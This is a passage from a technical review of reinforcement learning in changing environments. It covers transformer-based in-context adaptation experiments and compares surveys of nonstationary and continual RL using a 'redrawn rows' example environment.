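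Some theory supports this. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer (the type of network used in language models) with fixed weights can match the best possible regret rate in changing bandits. That rate is $T^{2/3}$ when the total change is bounded. Like other bandit results, the proof doesn't cover Markov decision processes in general.

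Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, tested how a language model handles an environment that changes during use. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The model never saw the map and had to infer it from earlier episodes in its input. The training data came from 250 maps, and the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes.

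In the test, the positions of the holes, start and goal on the map changed without warning after episode 30. Averaged over 50 trials, the model's reward dropped and then recovered almost to its previous level. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that the model prioritized recent episodes and disregarded old ones.

That conclusion fits the recovery, but the test was easy in two ways. The change came in the middle of the range of times used in training, so the model may partly have learned when a new map would appear. The change also replaced the whole map, so the best response was to ignore everything before it. Redrawing a single row would be a harder test, because most of the old evidence would still be valid. The model was also poor at exploring. Without forced random moves at the start, it tended to settle for bad routes, and it often walked in loops.

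Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) applied the same approach to real robots in *LocoFormer*. They trained a transformer in simulation on a wide variety of randomly generated robot bodies. Its memory covers up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. They tested it in simulation on ten kinds of unfamiliar robot, scoring how far each got towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The transformer scored 0.96 on average, and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot scored 0.99.

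These scores only measure adaptation to a new body. The evidence for adaptation to a change during use consists of demonstrations. A wheeled robot began to walk when its wheels locked. A four-legged robot with a locked knee walked on its other three legs, although its training had included no such damage.

An 18-second memory also acts as a sliding window, because older observations drop out. In the redrawn-row environment, a given row would have a 9 percent chance of changing within 896 steps at η = 0.0001 and a 59 percent chance at η = 0.001. At the lower rate, the agent would lose a lot of evidence that was still valid. At the higher rate, much of the remaining evidence would be misleading, so the agent would still have to work out which observations to rely on.

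### Were the changes randomly timed?

None of these experiments tested a stream of changes at random times, which is what redrawn rows produce.

| Experiment | When the dynamics changed | What was random |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (Dohare and colleagues) | every 2 million steps | the new friction |
| Drifting mass (Chua and colleagues) | every ten episodes | noise in the size of the change |
| Weakening motors and car (Iten and colleagues) | preset decay from a preset episode | nothing about the change |
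| Frozen Lake (Rentschler and Roberts) | after episode 30 | the new map |
| Damaged robots (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal) | single disturbances | no random schedule |

Random timing probably wouldn't alter the main finding about plasticity, since PPO's network deteriorated even when the friction stayed constant. The timing matters more for agents that discard data on a schedule. If the throttle changed at random, once every 15 episodes on average, and the agent still discarded its stored data every 15 episodes, it would wait about seven or eight episodes after a change for the next reset. The throttle would have a roughly 40 percent chance of changing again in that time.

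## What do the surveys cover, and how do they differ?

Many researchers treat a changing environment as a sequence of separate tasks, and they usually call their subject continual reinforcement learning. Those who prove regret bounds talk about nonstationary environments. Surveys of the two subjects overlap, but they differ on which subject includes the other and what a learner should achieve.

### Starting from the changing environment

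Padakandla's 2020 survey starts with the environment, which switches from one member of a family of decision processes to another at each change point. Redrawn rows fit this definition easily, because each redraw leads to a new member of an infinite family.

Padakandla divides methods by their horizon. Finite-horizon methods are designed to minimise regret over $T$ steps, and infinite-horizon methods are designed to find a policy that does well in the long run. A summary table lists five finite-horizon and six infinite-horizon methods, and records whether each needs a model, what mathematics it uses and whether it keeps old policies.

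The division between finite-horizon and infinite-horizon methods is not entirely clean. UCRL2 counts as a finite-horizon method, but its comparator is a long-run average reward and the process it learns never ends. The infinite-horizon group includes a version of Q-learning with a regret bound. The groups differ mainly in their aim. Finite-horizon methods try to lose little reward while learning, while infinite-horizon methods try to end up with a good policy. With redrawn rows, no policy stays good for long, so only the first aim makes much sense.

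Padakandla's main criticism of regret methods is that they limit losses during learning but don't produce a policy for controlling the system. This seems too harsh even for an episodic process that never changes. If an agent's regret averages 0.01 per episode, a policy picked at random from the ones it used will be, on average, 0.01 worse than the best policy.

Padakandla also says most methods need too much memory or computing power for practical systems. Some store a separate model for every set of conditions, and others spend a lot of computing time detecting changes or searching through possible futures. Padakandla suggests moving the work to a central server or replacing tables with function approximation.

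When rows are redrawn, the agent would gain almost nothing from storing the old transition probabilities, because old sets of rows practically never return. Memory isn't the obstacle, since in the earlier example with about 750 redraws (η = 0.0001), storing all 300 probabilities after each redraw would take only 225,000 numbers.

### Which gaps have closed?

Researchers have made progress on several of the gaps that Padakandla listed:

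- **Guarantees without a model.** Padakandla thought it would be hard to prove anything about methods that learn action values directly. Mao and colleagues did so the same year, for tables of action values in episodic processes.
- **Unknown patterns of change.** Several of the older methods had to know in advance how the environment would change. MASTER doesn't, although its tests for change can't trigger in runs of practical length.
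- **Quickest change detection.** Padakandla recommended borrowing this branch of statistics. Gerogiannis and colleagues later found that methods based on it beat MASTER, but they tested only bandits.
- **Large problems.** Linear function approximation has produced regret bounds that don't depend on the number of states. Iten and colleagues have since combined limits on old data with neural networks and tested the result on a real car.

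Padakandla also asked for methods that use the same scarce data to learn a policy and to detect changes. The exact belief calculation comes close to doing both for redrawn rows, but only if the agent knows η and the Dirichlet parameters.

Two other gaps remain largely open. Padakandla wanted theorists to drop the assumption that an agent can reach any state from any other, and MASTER still needs an upper bound on the diameter when there are no episodes.

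The other gap is safety while an agent adapts, for example when sudden bad weather impairs a self-driving car's sensors. Pan and colleagues mention a 2023 controller for data-centre cooling that is meant to adapt safely. Regret bounds don't help much with safety because they limit only the total reward an agent loses, and an agent can stay within that limit while doing something dangerous just after a change.

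### Starting from continual learning

Padakandla treats continual learning as a neighbouring field, while Khetarpal and colleagues treat a nonstationary Markov decision process as one type of continual reinforcement learning problem. Khetarpal and colleagues classify problems mainly by what changes and what drives the change. The states, actions, rewards, transitions or observations can change. The driver can be passive, active (if the changes depend on the agent's actions), a hybrid of the two, or "stationary" (if the tasks come from a fixed distribution).

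Redrawing the rows changes the transitions and rewards, which seems to fit Khetarpal and colleagues' verbal description of a passive driver. But the transitions also meet their formal definition of a stationary driver, which requires the expected value of every changing quantity to be the same at all times. Before anyone has seen the rows, each transition probability has an expected value of 0.1 at every step.

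Both labels have some merit. The rule for drawing rows never changes, as in multi-task learning, where each task is a draw from a fixed distribution. But successive sets of rows aren't independent draws, because a typical redraw replaces only one of the 30 rows. For an agent that knows the current rows, the expected transition probabilities change over time.

Khetarpal and colleagues also ask what structure the tasks share. They argue that an agent can't be guaranteed to generalise to states and actions it hasn't tried unless some structure in the environment connects them. Redrawn rows have no such structure. They do discuss an assumption close to redrawing a row, which is that a change can be large but affect only a few state variables. A redraw is also large and local, but it affects one row rather than one variable.

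The survey sorts methods into three families: retaining knowledge, using shared structure, and learning to learn. By a rough tally of the survey's citations, these account for 18.5, 40.8 and 40.7 percent of the approaches. Most of the work in the first two families depends on old tasks returning or new tasks resembling old ones, so it is of little use when rows are redrawn. Learning to learn is a little more useful, since an agent could learn how often rows change.

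### Starting from a sequence of tasks

Pan and colleagues criticise Khetarpal and colleagues for saying too little in their survey about scalability and the different settings in which researchers test agents. Pan and colleagues' own survey describes continual reinforcement learning as a balance between three abilities: learning new tasks, keeping old skills, and handling many tasks with limited memory and computing power. They sort methods by the kind of knowledge an agent stores or transfers, which can be policies, past experience, models of the dynamics, or rewards.

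They also distinguish four scenarios:

- In lifelong adaptation, only performance on new tasks counts.
- In non-stationarity learning, the tasks differ in their rewards or their transitions, and the agent has to do well on all of them.
- In task-incremental learning, the tasks differ in both.
- In task-agnostic learning, the agent isn't told which task it faces.

Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write for newcomers and don't aim to give a taxonomy. They begin with how the mammalian brain retains memories and pay special attention to robotics. They describe the most common continual learning problem as minimising the total error on all tasks so far. They say an agent for continual reinforcement learning must avoid forgetting, prevent tasks from interfering with one another, reuse what it knows and learn efficiently.

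The surveys use even basic terms differently. Padakandla uses "dynamically varying" and "non-stationary" interchangeably. Zuffer and colleagues call an environment dynamic if it changes fairly predictably but remains the same environment, and non-stationary if it changes irregularly and becomes a different one. Pan and colleagues note that researchers who use "lifelong" are usually interested in fast adaptation and those who use "continual" in preventing forgetting, though many treat the two words as synonyms.

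The table compares the three surveys that classify the whole field.

| | Padakandla | Khetarpal and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | one agent whose environment changes, with applications from traffic to robotics | any problem in which part of the environment changes, including other agents that learn | agents that face a stream of tasks, mostly with neural networks |
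| Classification of problems | finite or infinite horizon | what changes and what drives the change | how tasks differ, which ones count, and whether the agent knows the current one |
| Classification of methods | horizon, need for a model, mathematical tool, retention of old policies | retaining knowledge, using shared structure, learning to learn | knowledge stored: policies, experience, dynamics or rewards |
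| Yardstick | regret or long-run reward | reward, plus tests of seven abilities such as planning and reusing skills | average performance, forgetting, transfer and use of resources |
| Regret theory | a main category, with five methods | a brief mention of variation budgets | two methods with regret guarantees, but no variation budgets |

### Where do redrawn rows belong?

The surveys place redrawn rows in different categories. These rows fit best in Run and Ding's scheme, which classifies nonstationarity by what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is.

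| Survey | Where redrawn rows fit | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Padakandla | a family of processes with random change points | the process never ends, but regret methods count as finite-horizon |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | passive change in transitions and rewards | the formal definition also allows "stationary" |
| Pan and colleagues | task-agnostic learning | only the current rows count, as in lifelong adaptation |
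| Zuffer and colleagues | dynamic, because it remains one environment | the changes are unpredictable |
| Run and Ding | abrupt, hidden changes in transitions and rewards | nothing obvious |

The classification by Pan and colleagues also depends on whether the rewards are rescaled. Redrawing the rows changes both transitions and rewards, as in task-incremental learning, but the rewards change only because Kumar and colleagues rescale them to reduce noise. Without rescaling, the environment would fall under non-stationarity learning, even though rescaling doesn't affect the best policy for any set of rows.

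Zuffer and colleagues list continual learning separately from online learning, which they describe as adapting to the current task in real time. An agent has to adapt this way when rows are redrawn. By this description, the environment that Kumar and colleagues use to study continual learning is closer to online learning.

Much of the disagreement comes from what "task" means. If every redraw starts a new task, the run at η = 0.0001 has about 750 tasks, averaging 334 steps each. Continual World, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues describe, has sequences of only 10 or 20 robot tasks. They also note that most researchers assume each task lasts long enough for the agent to learn it. But in this run, an agent that spread its steps evenly would try each action in each state only about 11 times between redraws.

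The tasks also overlap. About half of the rows are still the same after 20 redraws, and about 3 percent after 100, so it is more natural to think of the problem as 30 pieces of knowledge that go out of date separately than as 750 tasks.

### Do the two literatures inform each other?

In their survey, Khetarpal and colleagues mention variation budgets in a short passage on passive change, citing Cheung and colleagues among others. Their open problems include how to specify tasks, evaluate agents and learn among other learners, but not how to guarantee low regret.

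Pan and colleagues list 219 references but leave out Padakandla's survey, MASTER and the papers on variation budgets. They include two methods with regret guarantees, but place them under policy merging and policy decomposition, alongside methods that have no such guarantees. Yet they call learning without explicit tasks a necessary step towards general AI and note that it is closely related to online learning. Regret theory already covers that problem, at least for small environments.

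Padakandla is the exception, covering both subjects and recommending that control methods use ideas from regret methods to guide their early exploration.

These citations are only indirect evidence, since a survey can miss work that researchers in the field know well. Differences in vocabulary may explain part of the gap. Pan and colleagues measured the field's popularity by counting papers that contain "continual reinforcement learning" or "lifelong reinforcement learning", a search that would miss many papers on nonstationary processes. Citation counts also don't show some of the overlap between the two areas. For example, Iten and colleagues combine a variation-budget bound with partial resets of a network's weights.

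The two groups also have more in common than their terms suggest. A standard measure in continual reinforcement learning is forward transfer, which shows whether earlier tasks help an agent learn a new one. Let $u$ be the agent's average score while it learns a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $b$ be the average score of an agent that learns the same task from scratch. Pan and colleagues define forward transfer as

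$$\frac{u-b}{1-b} = 1 - \frac{1-u}{1-b}$$

The right-hand side is the same quantity rearranged. If a score of 1 means doing as well as the best policy for the task, $1-u$ is the agent's dynamic regret per step and $1-b$ is the regret of learning from scratch. Forward transfer is then the share of the from-scratch regret that the agent avoids by using what it already knows. In practice these equalities are approximate, because experimenters measure scores at intervals and the best policy's score may not reach 1.

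Suppose that between redraws, an agent that starts from scratch averages 0.5 and an agent that keeps its estimates of the 29 unchanged rows averages 0.8. The second agent's forward transfer is 0.6, while an agent that restarts after every redraw has a forward transfer of zero. Forward transfer therefore measures the waste in full restarts, which neither the number of changes $L$ nor the variation budget $V$ reflects. Any upper bound on dynamic regret also gives a lower bound on forward transfer, once someone has measured how well an agent does from scratch.

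Forgetting scores are harder to connect with regret. Pan and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop in an agent's score on a task between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. An agent that scores 0.8 on each set of rows while training on it, and 0.2 on old sets at the end, has a forgetting score of 0.6 on those sets. An agent that never learns and always scores 0.2 has a perfect forgetting score of zero, but the first agent would have lower dynamic regret.

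To reconcile the two measures, Khetarpal and colleagues sensibly argue that an agent should weight past conditions by how well they represent the future. They also object to tests that show an agent each task once and then check how well it remembers them all, because an agent that has never seen a task return has no reason to retain old skills.

The surveys recommend benchmarks with an adjustable degree of nonstationarity. In the redrawn-row environment, η already provides one such control. A second could set the chance that a redraw restores an earlier row instead of creating a new one. Setting it to zero would give the existing environment. At higher values, an agent that remembered old rows could recognise them when they returned, and experimenters could measure how much its memory reduced regret.
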